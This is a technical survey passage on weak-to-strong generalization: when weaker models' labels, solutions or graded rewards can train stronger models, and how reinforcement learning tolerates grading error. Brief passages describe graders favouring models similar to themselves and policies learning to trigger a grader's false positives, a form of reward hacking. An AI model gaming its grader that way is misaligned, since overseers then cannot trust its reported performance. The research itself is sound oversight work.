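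Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic objection to the misfit approach in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*. If a student still has a misfit after full training, it can't represent its teacher's function, so it may be a different model rather than a stronger one. A large language model with all its parameters free to change can fit almost any set of labels, so something else has to stop it from copying its teacher.

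### Stopping before the student learns the noise

Medvedev and colleagues studied a student that could copy its teacher perfectly if it trained for long enough. Both models are two-layer networks whose first layer computes fixed random features, so training adjusts only the second layer. The teacher has few features but unlimited correct data, so all its error comes from its small size. The student has far more features, starts with its trainable weights at zero, and trains only on the teacher's labels.

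The teacher's function is a sum of components, and the student learns each component $k$ at its own rate $\lambda_k$. After training for time $t$, it has absorbed this fraction of the component:

$$1 - e^{-\lambda_k t}$$

Simple, broad patterns have high rates and fine detail has low ones. In this model the truth consists only of broad patterns, but the teacher has too few features to reproduce them without adding some fine detail.

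For example, suppose the true function has a single component, with a coefficient of 1 and a learning rate of 1. The teacher gives this component a coefficient of 0.95 and adds stray components, with learning rates of 0.01, whose squared coefficients sum to 0.0475. The teacher's error is then 0.05² + 0.0475 = 0.05. At time 5, the student has learned 99.3% of the teacher's true component but only 4.9% of the stray ones, and its error is about 0.003. By time 500, it has learned nearly all of both, and its error has risen to 0.049. Early stopping works here because the student learns the true component faster than the stray ones.

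Even with perfect timing, the student can't correct the coefficient from 0.95 to 1, which leaves an error of 0.05², the square of the teacher's error. Medvedev and colleagues proved that this is roughly the best possible result for any random-feature student with an optimally trained teacher. On a scale where always predicting zero gives an error of 1, the student's error is at least three-quarters of the square of the teacher's. Their exact formula gives a minimum of about 0.009 when the teacher's error is 0.1, and about 0.65 when it is 0.9. In a long chain of students, each teaching the next, the error is still at least a quarter of the square of the first teacher's.

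In October 2026, Oliveira and Paquette extended this analysis to truths that mix patterns of different complexity in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*. Their results rely on an approximation that matches simulations well but that they haven't proved for these networks. If the teacher is large enough to learn every pattern, the student improves greatly when training stops at any time after it has learned the most complex pattern in the truth and before it reaches the detail at the limit of the teacher's capacity.

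The student may still fall short of the quadratic limit, because a stopping time that suits one pattern can be too late for another. In one of the paper's examples, the inputs have $d$ dimensions and the teacher's error shrinks as $d^{-3}$. The quadratic limit would be $d^{-6}$, but the best student's error shrinks only as $d^{-5}$.

The outcome is much worse if the truth includes a pattern that the teacher is too small to represent. Then no stopping time improves on the teacher by more than a constant factor, even if the missing pattern is a tiny part of the truth and the teacher's error is low. The student can't recover that pattern by filtering out the noise the teacher added.

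This limit does not apply directly to language models. The student in these proofs starts from zero, and its only advantage is that it learns some patterns faster than others. A pretrained language model may already contain the pattern its teacher lacks and need only a hint about which task to perform. The limit is a better guide for tasks where pretraining has given the student little useful knowledge.

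### Too many labels

A student can also beat its teacher without early stopping. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Zeinalpour and Najafi (September 2026) gave the teacher and the student the same linear model and training rule, and trained both to completion. The student could still beat the teacher if the number of teacher labels fell within a certain range.

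With 1,000 or more labels, a linear student with 1,000 input dimensions can solve for all the teacher's coefficients and becomes an exact copy. With 400 labels, many solutions fit, and the training rule selects the one with the smallest coefficients. Averaged over all directions, this solution retains 40% of the teacher's function, with more retained in directions where the inputs vary a lot and less where they vary little. If most of the teacher's noise lies in the low-variation directions, the student loses a larger share of the noise than of the signal. If the inputs vary equally in every direction, it loses the same share of both and gains nothing.

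With too few labels, the student may lose too much of the signal. The lower end of the range depends on how noisy the teacher's own training data was and on how quickly the variance falls from one direction to the next. Zeinalpour and Najafi assume that the variance in direction $i$ is $i^{-\alpha}$. When $\alpha$ is between 1 and 2, any fixed fraction of the 1,000 labels helps in the limit of many dimensions. When $\alpha$ is between 2 and about 2.4, the fraction has to exceed a critical value. If the noise is high, the range can split in two, so that a small number of labels helps, a moderate number doesn't, and a large number does.

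In another setup, the student had more features than its teacher. Having too few labels could still filter out the teacher's errors. Having too few student features could also filter them out, and in that case extra labels helped.

The exact thresholds are hard to apply to language models. The OpenAI students began to overfit within a single epoch, which a simple count of parameters and labels would not predict. A model with billions of parameters has far more parameters than labels in almost any fine-tuning run, so by that count it should never get close to copying its teacher. Fine-tuning presumably changes a model in far fewer independent ways than its parameter count implies, but the theory doesn't give the number. There is some evidence for the general pattern. Zeinalpour and Najafi cite a 2025 study of language models by Busbridge and colleagues, in which extra teacher-labelled data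 eventually eliminated the student's advantage.

More labels can also make the method work. *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2025) studies a teacher whose labels are barely better than coin flips. The student could represent the teacher's function exactly, but its features emphasise the correct direction more strongly than the teacher's do. With too few labels the student guesses at random, but beyond a threshold number of labels its accuracy approaches 100%. It fits every training label, including the wrong ones, but spreads the effect of the errors across so many other features that they hardly matter for new inputs. This doesn't conflict with the range result, because the student still has more features than labels.

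This seems to conflict with Medvedev and colleagues, who conclude that a student can't do much with a teacher that is only slightly better than chance. The difference is partly due to how they measure success. Suppose that in the earlier example the teacher's coefficient on the true component were 0.01 instead of 0.95, with stray components about ten times as large. If a positive output means "yes" and a negative one means "no", and the components are normally distributed, the teacher would be right about 53% of the time. A student that removed all the stray components would output the truth multiplied by 0.01. Its squared error would be 0.98, almost as bad as always outputting zero, but it would answer every question correctly.

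### What pretraining contributes

In the pooling example, the student could already recognise similar questions. A language model gets that ability largely from pretraining. Yao, Wang and colleagues model this in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (May 2026). In their model, the correct label depends on an input's position along one hidden direction, and the curve relating the two has no linear or quadratic trend that would reveal the direction. A student that starts in a random direction in a high-dimensional space is almost at right angles to the hidden one. It never finds the hidden direction, even from correct labels, unless it has far more examples than dimensions.

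In this model, pretraining finds the direction in which unlabelled data varies most. If that direction is close enough to the hidden true direction, training on weak labels pulls the student closer until the teacher's bias balances the pull. The remaining error includes a term $2\phi^2/\mu^2$, where $\phi$ is a limit on the teacher's bias and $\mu$ is the strength of the pull towards the truth. Halving the bias would cut this term by three-quarters, but more labels from the same teacher would not reduce it. The proof requires the student to start within a few degrees of the truth, though in simulations about 50 degrees was close enough.

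The team then tested students based on 154 pretraining checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, using models of about 1 billion parameters as teachers. The task was to predict preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. Students based on early checkpoints (roughly the first 15 for Pythia) did worse than their teacher. Students based on later checkpoints did better than their teacher, and then their accuracy levelled off and fluctuated.

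The teacher stayed the same throughout, so a barely pretrained student was probably the weaker of the two models. That would explain the early failures more simply than the phase transition the team describes. The plateau could reflect either the teacher's bias or the limits of the student's own features.

Yao and colleagues also found that students did better when a linear classifier could read the relevant concepts from a checkpoint's internal activations. For Pythia on harmlessness, this accounted for about 90% of the variation between checkpoints and was a better predictor than pretraining loss. We would expect a close relationship because the students were themselves linear classifiers on frozen activations, and it might be weaker with full fine-tuning.

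### When the two models make the same mistakes

So far the teacher has contributed only a noisy version of the truth. But it may also be right about things that the student would get wrong even after training on correct labels. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, call this complementary knowledge. To look for it, they needed a measure of how similar two models' mistakes are. Raw agreement won't do, because two accurate models agree most of the time simply by being right. Their measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), corrects for this:

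$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often the two models choose the same option, based on the probabilities they give to each, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often they would do so if their mistakes were unrelated. If two models are each 70% accurate on four-option questions, then by chance both would be right on 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of questions and would choose the same wrong option on 0.3 × 0.3 / 3 = 3%, so $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 0.52. If they actually agree 76% of the time, CAPA is (0.76 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.5. A score of 0 means their mistakes are unrelated, and a score of 1 means they always agree.

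The team trained 12 pairs of models on 15 of the language tasks from the OpenAI experiments. Students gained more on tasks where their initial mistakes were less like the teacher's, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain. Much of this correlation came from differences in accuracy between the two models. Controlling for those differences weakened it to −0.35, so similarity explained about an eighth of the remaining variation. The effect is modest, but a developer can measure similarity before training.

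Before training, the strong models averaged 75.1%, lower than their fine-tuned teachers at 79.2%. Weak labels brought them to 82.5%, and correct labels to 86.3%. Goel and colleagues then split the test questions according to which models had answered them correctly:

| Teacher | Strong model trained on correct labels | Accuracy of student trained on weak labels |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 71.9% |
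| Right | Wrong | 42.2% |

The 71.9% fits the idea that weak labels mainly bring out what the student can already do. Goel and colleagues attribute the 42.2% to knowledge the student picked up from its teacher. That probably explains some of it, but the tasks are yes-or-no questions, and two training runs of the same model will differ on borderline cases anyway.

A student could in principle score above the strong ceiling of 86.3%. It would score 89.2% if it correctly answered every question that either the teacher or the model trained on correct labels gets right. The average scores give a PGR of 46% with 86.3% as the ceiling, and 33% with 89.2%. To reach 89.2%, the student would have to work out which model to trust on each question, and nobody has shown how to do that without correct labels.

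A teacher has less to add if it makes the same mistakes as its student, and such overlap may be becoming more common. Among 130 models that Goel and colleagues compared on two multiple-choice benchmarks, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. The models date from early 2025 or before, and the team didn't vary similarity experimentally, so the results don't show how much the trend would reduce the gains from weak labels.

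The researchers also had nine models judge free-text answers without a reference answer, and all nine favoured models similar to themselves, even after allowing for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). A grader that resembles its policy may therefore miss the mistakes the policy is most likely to make.

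### Reasoning and reinforcement learning

Most of these proofs keep the student's features fixed. Full fine-tuning changes the features, and so changes which questions the student treats as similar. The student might learn to identify the kinds of questions its teacher gets wrong, and errors that looked random at first would then become predictable. Proofs that assume fixed features therefore probably overstate how easily a teacher's errors can be filtered out in a long training run.

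Reinforcement learning is further from the theory. The misfit bound averages over a fixed population of inputs, but in GRPO the grader scores responses that the policy has written, and these change as the policy learns. Suppose a grader wrongly accepts any response with a certain odd phrase, and one early response in a thousand contains it. The error hardly affects the grader's average accuracy, but every time the grader accepts the phrase, training makes it more common. (Theories of noisy rewards, which are separate from this work, deal with how grading errors alter each update.)

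Worked solutions raise a different problem, even in ordinary fine-tuning, because pooling depends on averaging and two proofs that take different routes have no useful average. A student can pool final answers, as one of the Claude agents did in mathematics, but doing so doesn't identify which steps to imitate.

Errors also build up over a solution. If a teacher gets each of 20 steps right 98% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, about 67% of its solutions will be error-free. A student that halved the error rate per step would raise that to 82%. But if the teacher always gets one particular step wrong, every solution that needs that step will contain the mistake, and the student will have no correct version to learn from.

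## Can a smaller model supply solutions and answer keys for a larger reasoning model?

A smaller model can supply both, but in most published tests it was about as good at the task as the larger one, or the training also drew correct answers from another source. The smaller model can write worked solutions for the larger one to imitate, or it can supply only final answers, which serve as the answer key in reinforcement learning. A newer method measures how reinforcement learning changed the smaller model and pushes the larger one in the same direction.

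### Worked solutions

In *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025) had small Qwen2.5 models solve problems from the MATH training set, then fine-tuned larger Qwen2.5 models on the solutions. The small models had already been trained with GRPO, with rewards for correct answers. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500.

| Student, before training | Teacher | After training on all the teacher's solutions | After training on correct ones only | After GRPO on the student itself |
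|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 60.2% | 0.5B, 32.2% | 52.0% | 69.2% | 80.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 60.2% | 1.5B, 59.0% | 71.2% | 79.0% | 80.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, 62.2% | 1.5B, 59.0% | 70.2% | 76.0% | 80.6% |

Training on the weakest teacher's solutions produced a gain of nine points when only the correct ones were kept, and a loss of eight points without that selection. Selecting the correct solutions required an answer key and did not rely on the teacher's judgement of its own work.

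Yuan and colleagues report that a weak teacher can recover 94% of what reinforcement learning would achieve. That figure is for a student trained on the 1.5B teacher's correct solutions, on a scale that runs from the teacher's score (0%) to the score of a student trained with GRPO (100%). Like PGR, the scale ignores the student's score before training, so the unfiltered 0.5B solutions get 41% even though they made the student worse.

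The 1.5B teacher's solutions were useful even when their final answers were wrong. Training only on solutions with wrong answers raised a 7B student's average over five benchmarks from 30.7% to 43.8%, while training on correct ones raised it to 50.8%. The student probably learned to reason at length more than it learned mathematics. After it trained on the 1.5B teacher's solutions, its answers to one set of competition problems grew from about 880 tokens to 1,550. A 32B teacher that had not been through reinforcement learning was a worse source than the 1.5B teacher, which had. The student scored 67.2% on MATH-500 after training on the 32B teacher's solutions and 71.2% after training on the 1.5B teacher's. This fits the conclusion of *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) that success depends largely on what a model can do before reinforcement learning begins.

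Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) also used a weaker model's failures in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories*. Their tasks, which each take many actions, were shopping on a simulated website, running simulated science experiments and doing household chores in a text-based world. The weaker model, Llama-2-7B fine-tuned on expert demonstrations, attempted each task several times, and the environment scored every attempt from 0 to 1. The researchers then merged attempts that began with the same actions into a tree. Each fork marks where a better attempt and a worse one diverged.

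The stronger model, Llama-2-13B, was trained in two ways. One taught it to prefer the better branch at each fork, and the other taught it to imitate the best path found by searching the tree. On the science tasks, Llama-2-7B had an average score of 41.2 and Llama-2-13B scored 53.6 after training on expert demonstrations. Learning from the forks brought the larger model to 55.4, and imitating the best paths brought it to 58.2.

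The failed attempts seem to have contributed the smaller part of the gain. In a test on the household tasks with Llama-3-8B, the baseline scored 59.7. Contrasting good and bad attempts at random scored 60.4, contrasting them at forks scored 61.9, and imitating the best paths scored 65.7. Failed attempts help the search avoid bad branches, but the model that learned from the best paths never trained on a failure directly. In every version, the environment determined which attempts had gone well, so the weaker model only had to explore.

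### Answer keys

An answer key requires less of the teacher than a worked solution, but a wrong key can reward wrong reasoning. *SwS* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) finds problems that a policy keeps failing and has another model write new ones on the same concepts, which then need answer keys. A strong reasoning model normally supplies the answers. For policies with no stronger model to learn from, the paper tests a weaker teacher, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. The student was Qwen2.5-7B after a first round of reinforcement learning.

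A problem must pass two checks to be kept. More than half of the teacher's attempts must agree on an answer, and the student must give that same answer in at least a quarter of its attempts. The team designed the second check to remove problems that are too hard, but it also removes problems with wrong answer keys. There are usually many ways to get a problem wrong, so the student will seldom reach the same wrong answer as the teacher, and its measured accuracy will be close to zero, as if the problem were too hard.

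Liang and colleagues tested the checks on MATH-500, where the true answers are known. A single attempt by the teacher was right 80.6% of the time.

| Keys kept | Problems | Correct keys | Wrong keys (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher's most common answer | 500 | 85.4% | 73 |
| Only if more than half its attempts agree | 444 | 94.4% | 25 |
| Only if the student also gives that answer often enough | 407 | 97.5% | 10 |

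Most of the improvement came from agreement among the teacher's own answers. The student's check removed about 15 more wrong keys, but also about 22 right ones.

The ten or so wrong keys that remain are probably more harmful than the average wrong key. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) distinguishes wrong keys that the policy can produce from those it can't. Under GRPO, the policy learns nothing from a key that none of its responses match, but if some responses match a wrong key, training reinforces the mistake. The student's check therefore removes many keys that would have done little harm and keeps the mistakes that both models make. The error rate on the new problems could also be higher than 2.5%, since a model wrote them and some may have no sound answer.

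The student's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest of 30 hard problems, rose from 13.8% to 17.5%, although the teacher scored only 7.2%. But the teacher is a mathematics specialist of the same size as the student, and it was initially ahead in six of the seven MATH-500 categories. The student tended to gain more where the teacher had been further ahead. It gained 9.2 points in counting and probability, where the teacher had led by 10.2, and only 0.7 in geometry, the one category where the teacher was behind. Apart from the AIME result, this looks more like learning from a stronger teacher than from a weaker one.

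### Problems the student can't solve

A teacher can help most on problems that it can solve and the student almost never can. The SwS check drops exactly those problems. Critique-GRPO, the method in *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), concentrates on them instead. When every response in a GRPO group is wrong, a model reads a failed response and a critique, then writes a corrected version, which is added to the group.

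The policy normally corrects its own work, but in one test a weaker model, Qwen3-8B-Base, wrote the corrections for Qwen3-8B. The policy's average over eight benchmarks rose from 53.23% to 65.55%, compared with 63.75% for ordinary GRPO. More than two-thirds of that 1.8-point advantage came from AIME 2024, where the policy solved three more of the 30 problems than with ordinary GRPO. It did slightly worse on three of the other four mathematics benchmarks.

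This is weak evidence that a less capable model can teach a more capable one. The two models are the same size, and the critique included the true answer, so the weaker model only had to write a solution that reached it. The policy also did slightly better (66.29%) when it wrote its own corrections from the same kind of critique.

### Passing on the change

A model trained to copy a weaker model's behaviour can also pick up the weaker model's limits. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained R1-Distill-7B to match the token probabilities of JustRL-1.5B on responses that the larger model had written. The training lowered the larger model's score on AIME 2024 from 56.7% to about 50%, close to the smaller model's 51.3%.

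Yet the smaller model had improved a great deal. It began as R1-Distill-1.5B, which scored 28.5%, and reinforcement learning added almost 23 points. Direct On-Policy Distillation (Direct-OPD) tries to pass on that improvement alone:

1. Developers run reinforcement learning on the small model, where sampling is cheap, and keep a copy from before and one from after.
2. The larger model writes a response to a prompt.
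3. At each position in the response, the training program takes the tokens that the larger model considers most likely and looks up their probabilities under both copies of the small model. The difference between the two log-probabilities is the token's reward.
4. The update makes tokens with positive rewards more probable and those with negative rewards less probable. As in GRPO, a penalty limits drift from the starting point.

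For a token $v$ that follows the text $s$, the reward is

$$r(v) = \log \pi_{\text{after}}(v \mid s) - \log \pi_{\text{before}}(v \mid s)$$

Suppose reinforcement learning raised the small model's probability of writing "check" at some point from 5% to 10%, and the larger model already gives it 20%. Copying the small model would pull the larger one down towards 10%. Under Direct-OPD, the reward is log(0.10/0.05) ≈ +0.69, so the larger model's probability rises from 20%. Preferences that reinforcement learning left unchanged in the small model, including mistaken ones, cancel out of this reward, but bad habits it picked up during that training do not.

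Mathematically, this difference can be treated as a reward. If reinforcement learning maximises a reward $R$ minus a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the starting policy, the best possible policy gives each response $y$ a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{before}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$. The log-probability difference for a whole response is then $R(y)/\beta$ plus a constant that is the same for every response to that prompt. Comparing the two copies of the small model therefore recovers the reward, up to scale and that constant. A real training run stops short of this optimum, so the recovered reward is only approximate.

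Feng and colleagues applied the change from JustRL-1.5B to three larger models:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B, before and after its own reinforcement learning | 28.5% → 51.3% | 24.0% → 37.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, before and after Direct-OPD | 48.3% → 58.3% | 36.8% → 43.2% |
| R1-Distill-7B, before and after Direct-OPD | 56.7% → 63.1% | 40.5% → 48.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, before and after Direct-OPD | 72.5% → 77.6% | 65.6% → 68.8% |

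The transfer to Qwen3-1.7B took about four hours on eight A100 chips, or 32 chip-hours, not counting the small model's own training. In a separate experiment, 1,500 steps of reinforcement learning on R1-Distill-1.5B took about 160 hours on 32 chips, or 5,120 chip-hours, and reinforcement learning on R1-Distill-7B took twice as long. Training the small model and then transferring to the larger one therefore took about half as much compute as training the larger one directly. The saving would be greater if one small run were reused for several larger models. The indirect route also gave R1-Distill-7B a higher score on AIME 2025 than direct training did for the same number of reinforcement learning steps.

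The reward is useful only where the difference between the small model's two copies is informative about the larger model's text. In one test, training on the first 2,000 tokens of each response gave an average AIME score of 48.8%, while training on the first 6,000 gave 45.6%. Feng and colleagues suggest that the later parts of a long response are unfamiliar to the small model, so the two copies can differ sharply there even when the difference isn't informative. The best penalty strength also varied between pairs of models, and a higher reward sometimes came with lower accuracy.

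A second group, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), has since tested Direct-OPD in *Waypoint-OPD*, with Qwen3-4B as the small model and students of 8, 14 and 30 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning raised the small model's score on seven mathematics benchmarks from 24.8% to 56.1%. The students started at 26–28% and reached 54.0%, 57.6% and 56.0% with Direct-OPD. The group's own version adds a copy of the small model from the middle of its training and weakens the reward wherever the small model's early and late changes point in different directions. This raised the students' scores by another 1.6 to 2.2 points.

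These students had more parameters than their teacher but were far behind it when the transfer began. They finished close to its level, even though the method is supposed to avoid the small model's limits. Hou and colleagues didn't compare the results with running reinforcement learning directly on the students, so nobody knows how much more the students could have improved.

The student seems to pick up a way of reasoning from the teacher rather than knowledge of particular answers. *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026) trained students to match a teacher's token probabilities on the students' own responses. Teachers that had been through additional reinforcement learning were effective even on problems they never solved, while teachers trained with the same recipe as the student were ineffective even on problems they always solved. The wrong but useful solutions from the 1.5B teacher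 also suggest that the student learns a way of reasoning. *Allspark* (2026) transfers a way of reasoning through text alone. It uses reinforcement learning to train a small model to take turns extending a chain of reasoning, then has the small model alternate with a larger one whose parameters stay fixed.

### Which teachers were really weaker?

Several of these teachers were stronger relative to their students than their parameter counts suggest. The SwS teacher outperformed its student on most topics, Hou and colleagues' teacher outperformed all its students, and the 1.5B model that taught Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored only about a point lower than its student on MATH-500.

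The student was clearly better than its teacher in the agent tasks, in the experiment with the 0.5B model's solutions, and when R1-Distill-7B and Qwen3-4B were trained with Direct-OPD. In the agent tasks, the environment identified the good attempts. The 0.5B model's solutions helped only after the wrong ones were filtered out using an answer key. Both results show that a weak model can supply useful training data when it is checked by something more reliable.

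Direct-OPD is the best evidence that a clearly weaker model can improve a stronger one without using correct answers to train the stronger model. Reinforcement learning on the small model did need them, so the method still depends on problems with checkable answers. The gains were also modest for Qwen3-4B, which started 21 points ahead of its teacher on AIME 2024. It solved about one and a half more problems out of 30 on that exam, and one more on AIME 2025.

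## How much grading error can reinforcement learning absorb?

Reinforcement learning can absorb a lot of random grading error. In two sets of experiments, policies lost only about two to four points when researchers reversed 30–40% of the grades. They lose more when the wrong grades follow the mistakes that models actually make, and some policies are much more fragile than others.

### Where J comes from

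Suppose a grader accepts 10% of wrong responses and rejects 20% of right ones, and its errors depend on nothing else. A right response then scores 0.8 on average and a wrong one 0.1. If $r^*$ is the score a response deserves (1 or 0), $\rho^+$ is the false-positive rate and $\rho^-$ is the false-negative rate, the expected score is

$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid r^*] = \rho^+ + (1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-)\,r^* = \rho^+ + J r^*$$

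In this case that is 0.1 + 0.7$r^*$. GRPO subtracts the group's average from every score, which removes the constant 0.1 and leaves the true reward multiplied by $J$. If half the responses in a group are right, the group's average score is 0.45, so right responses score 0.35 above it on average and wrong ones 0.35 below. With a perfect grader, the differences would be 0.5. The errors make the signal 30% weaker, but right responses still score higher on average than wrong ones.

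GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the grader's scores, $\sigma$, which the errors also change. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that the average gap in advantage between right and wrong responses is $J/\sigma$. When the policy is right half the time, the errors barely affect $\sigma$, and the gap falls by about 30%, from 2 to 1.41. When the policy is right only 10% of the time, the errors raise $\sigma$ from 0.30 to 0.38, and the gap falls by 44%. The same grader therefore shrinks the gap proportionally more on hard questions (and on very easy ones).

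Rad and colleagues use this gap to predict how $p$, the policy's probability of giving a wrong response, changes during training:

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate. Every other term on the right-hand side is positive, so the sign of $J$ decides the direction of change. If $J$ is above 0, wrong responses become rarer and eventually disappear. If $J$ is 0, the grader accepts correct and wrong responses equally often, and the policy only drifts. If $J$ is below 0, the grader accepts wrong responses more often than correct ones, and the policy becomes less accurate. As long as $J$ is positive, noise in this model slows training without changing where it ends up, and halving $J$ roughly doubles the number of steps.

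The prediction holds only if the policy already gets some answers right and training does not penalize moving away from the starting model. At $p = 1$, there are no correct answers to reinforce. With a penalty, training settles where the reward and the penalty balance, and a lower $J$ moves that point closer to the starting model. Noise then lowers the final accuracy however long training runs.

### Random errors in code

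Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python. They used unit tests to determine whether each program was right, then flipped the results at random, independently for each response. They used groups of eight responses and no penalty for drift, and ran each setting five times. The policy started at 12.8% accuracy.

| False positives | False negatives | J | Accuracy after training |
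|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The direction of learning matched the theory in every case. At a $J$ of 0.7, the policy made 73% of the gain it made with perfect grading. But training stopped after 1,410 steps, so the results don't show whether the noisy runs would have caught up. At a $J$ of −0.1, the policy collapsed much faster than such a small negative value would suggest. Rad and colleagues think overlong responses may have contributed, because they automatically scored zero, which added false negatives.

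In the two settings with a $J$ of 0.3, false positives do more harm than false negatives. At the starting accuracy, the grader with only false negatives accepts fewer than 4% of responses, all of them correct. The grader with only false positives accepts 74%, and more than four in five of those are wrong. These accepted wrong answers raise $\sigma$, so $J/\sigma$ is only 0.68, compared with 1.56 for the other grader.

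That comparison assumes large groups. In groups of eight, the signal is only about 25% stronger with false negatives than with false positives, because 73% of the groups contain no accepted response and so provide no training signal.

The same formula implies that the order should reverse once the policy is right more than half the time, because false negatives then raise $\sigma$ more. Rad and colleagues cite their predictions for late training as support for the higher cost of false positives, but those predictions point the other way. With no false negatives, the remaining error shrinks as $1/t^2$, and with some it shrinks only as $1/t$. Their warning about false positives therefore applies mainly to tasks the policy usually fails. (False positives that the policy can learn to trigger are dangerous at any accuracy.)

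### Flipping whole questions

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, found even greater tolerance for grading error in mathematics. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B with PPO, the older method on which GRPO is based, using four responses per question. Flipping a question meant reversing the grades of all four responses. With 40% of questions flipped, which makes $J$ 0.2, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with a peak of 75.85% with correct grades. Training failed when 50% of questions were flipped, which makes $J$ 0.

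Much of that rise had little to do with whether the answers were right. In another experiment, Lv and colleagues ignored the answers and rewarded 40 phrases typical of careful reasoning, such as "we know that". Accuracy peaked at 70.21%, then fell as the policy's reasoning grew so long that it ran out of space before answering. Training on correct grades raised accuracy only 5.6 points above that peak, and flipping the grades on 40% of questions lowered accuracy by 3.8 points. If the phrase reward is the right baseline, the noise removed about two-thirds of what the grades contributed.

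Tolerance of grading error also depended on the model. Llama-3.1-8B learned less than Qwen even from correct grades, and Gupta and Joshi report that it collapsed when grades were flipped on 30% of questions. At that error rate $J$ is 0.4, so the theory predicts slower learning but no collapse.

Lv and colleagues flipped whole questions because they believed flipping individual responses would only slow training. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, compared the two and found the opposite. They used GRPO to train two models on 374 Python problems, each with three unit tests, and flipped 10% of the results in four ways. The table gives the average score on 90 other problems after training, where passing every test scores 1.

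| What the researchers flipped | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| Every result in a group of responses | 0.883 | 0.895 |
| One test's results across a group | 0.881 | 0.869 |
| Every result for one response | 0.863 | 0.835 |
| Single test results | 0.852 | 0.864 |

$J$ is 0.8 in all four noisy settings, yet flipping at the level of individual responses lowered scores by 2 to 5 points, while flipping whole groups caused no measurable drop. Most of these settings had only one or two runs, so the effect sizes are rough.

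Simple right-or-wrong grades show how the difference could arise. Flipping every grade in a group reverses every advantage. If this happens to 10% of groups, nine updates in ten are correct and one is the exact opposite, so the average is 80% of the correct update. A group of eight wrong answers still has tied grades after such a flip, so it has no effect. If each grade is instead flipped independently at the same rate, 57% of such groups will contain at least one answer wrongly graded as correct, which GRPO will reinforce strongly.

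As whole-group noise increased, Qwen's average over two late checkpoints stayed within 1 point of the clean result up to a 20% flip rate. It was 2 points lower at 30% and much lower from 40% upwards. The differences up to 30% are smaller than the uncertainty. At 20%, for example, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. The policy also lost 0.25 whenever it failed to put its code in the required format, and the noise did not affect this penalty, so some of the improvement from a starting score of 0.487 probably came from better formatting.

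Plesner and colleagues also tried unequal error rates, but their experiment couldn't show whether false positives or false negatives do more harm. For each group, they made one random decision about whether to flip the grades of all the right results, and another for all the wrong ones. With error rates of 10% and 20%, the advantages are correct 72% of the time, reversed 2% of the time, and zero the other 26%, when all the grades are the same. Swapping the two rates gives the same percentages. On average, the advantage is 70% of its correct value, which is $J$ again, but without the extra factor from the standard deviation.

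Real checkers probably fall between the two kinds of noise. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of mathematics checkers in which failures within a group of eight had a correlation of 0.53, though some of that correlation may reflect how hard each question was.

El Mansouri and colleagues report the largest losses from random flips in the same survey. Independent flips lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending largely on the model. Their training ran for a fixed number of epochs and penalized drift from the starting model, so the theory would predict lower final scores. It also left out GRPO's cap on changes in token probability. In a short test, restoring the cap raised accuracy under noise by about 6 points. The noise tolerance in the other studies may therefore depend partly on their training settings.

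### Wrong labels from a model

A model that grades badly tends to misjudge particular questions, and it often repeats the same mistake each time a question comes up. If grades are instead flipped at random, the errors change from one pass through the data to the next, so their effects can cancel out.

To test graders with natural errors, Lv and colleagues trained three reward models to judge helpfulness, with accuracies of 85%, 75% and 65%. They used each to train Qwen-2.5-7B, then had GPT-4o compare the resulting policies on 200 prompts. The win rate of the policy trained with the 85% grader exceeded its loss rate by only 4 percentage points against the policy trained with the 75% grader, but by 25 points against the one trained with the 65% grader. The weakest grader also gave good and bad responses similar scores, so its errors may not be the only reason its policy did worse.

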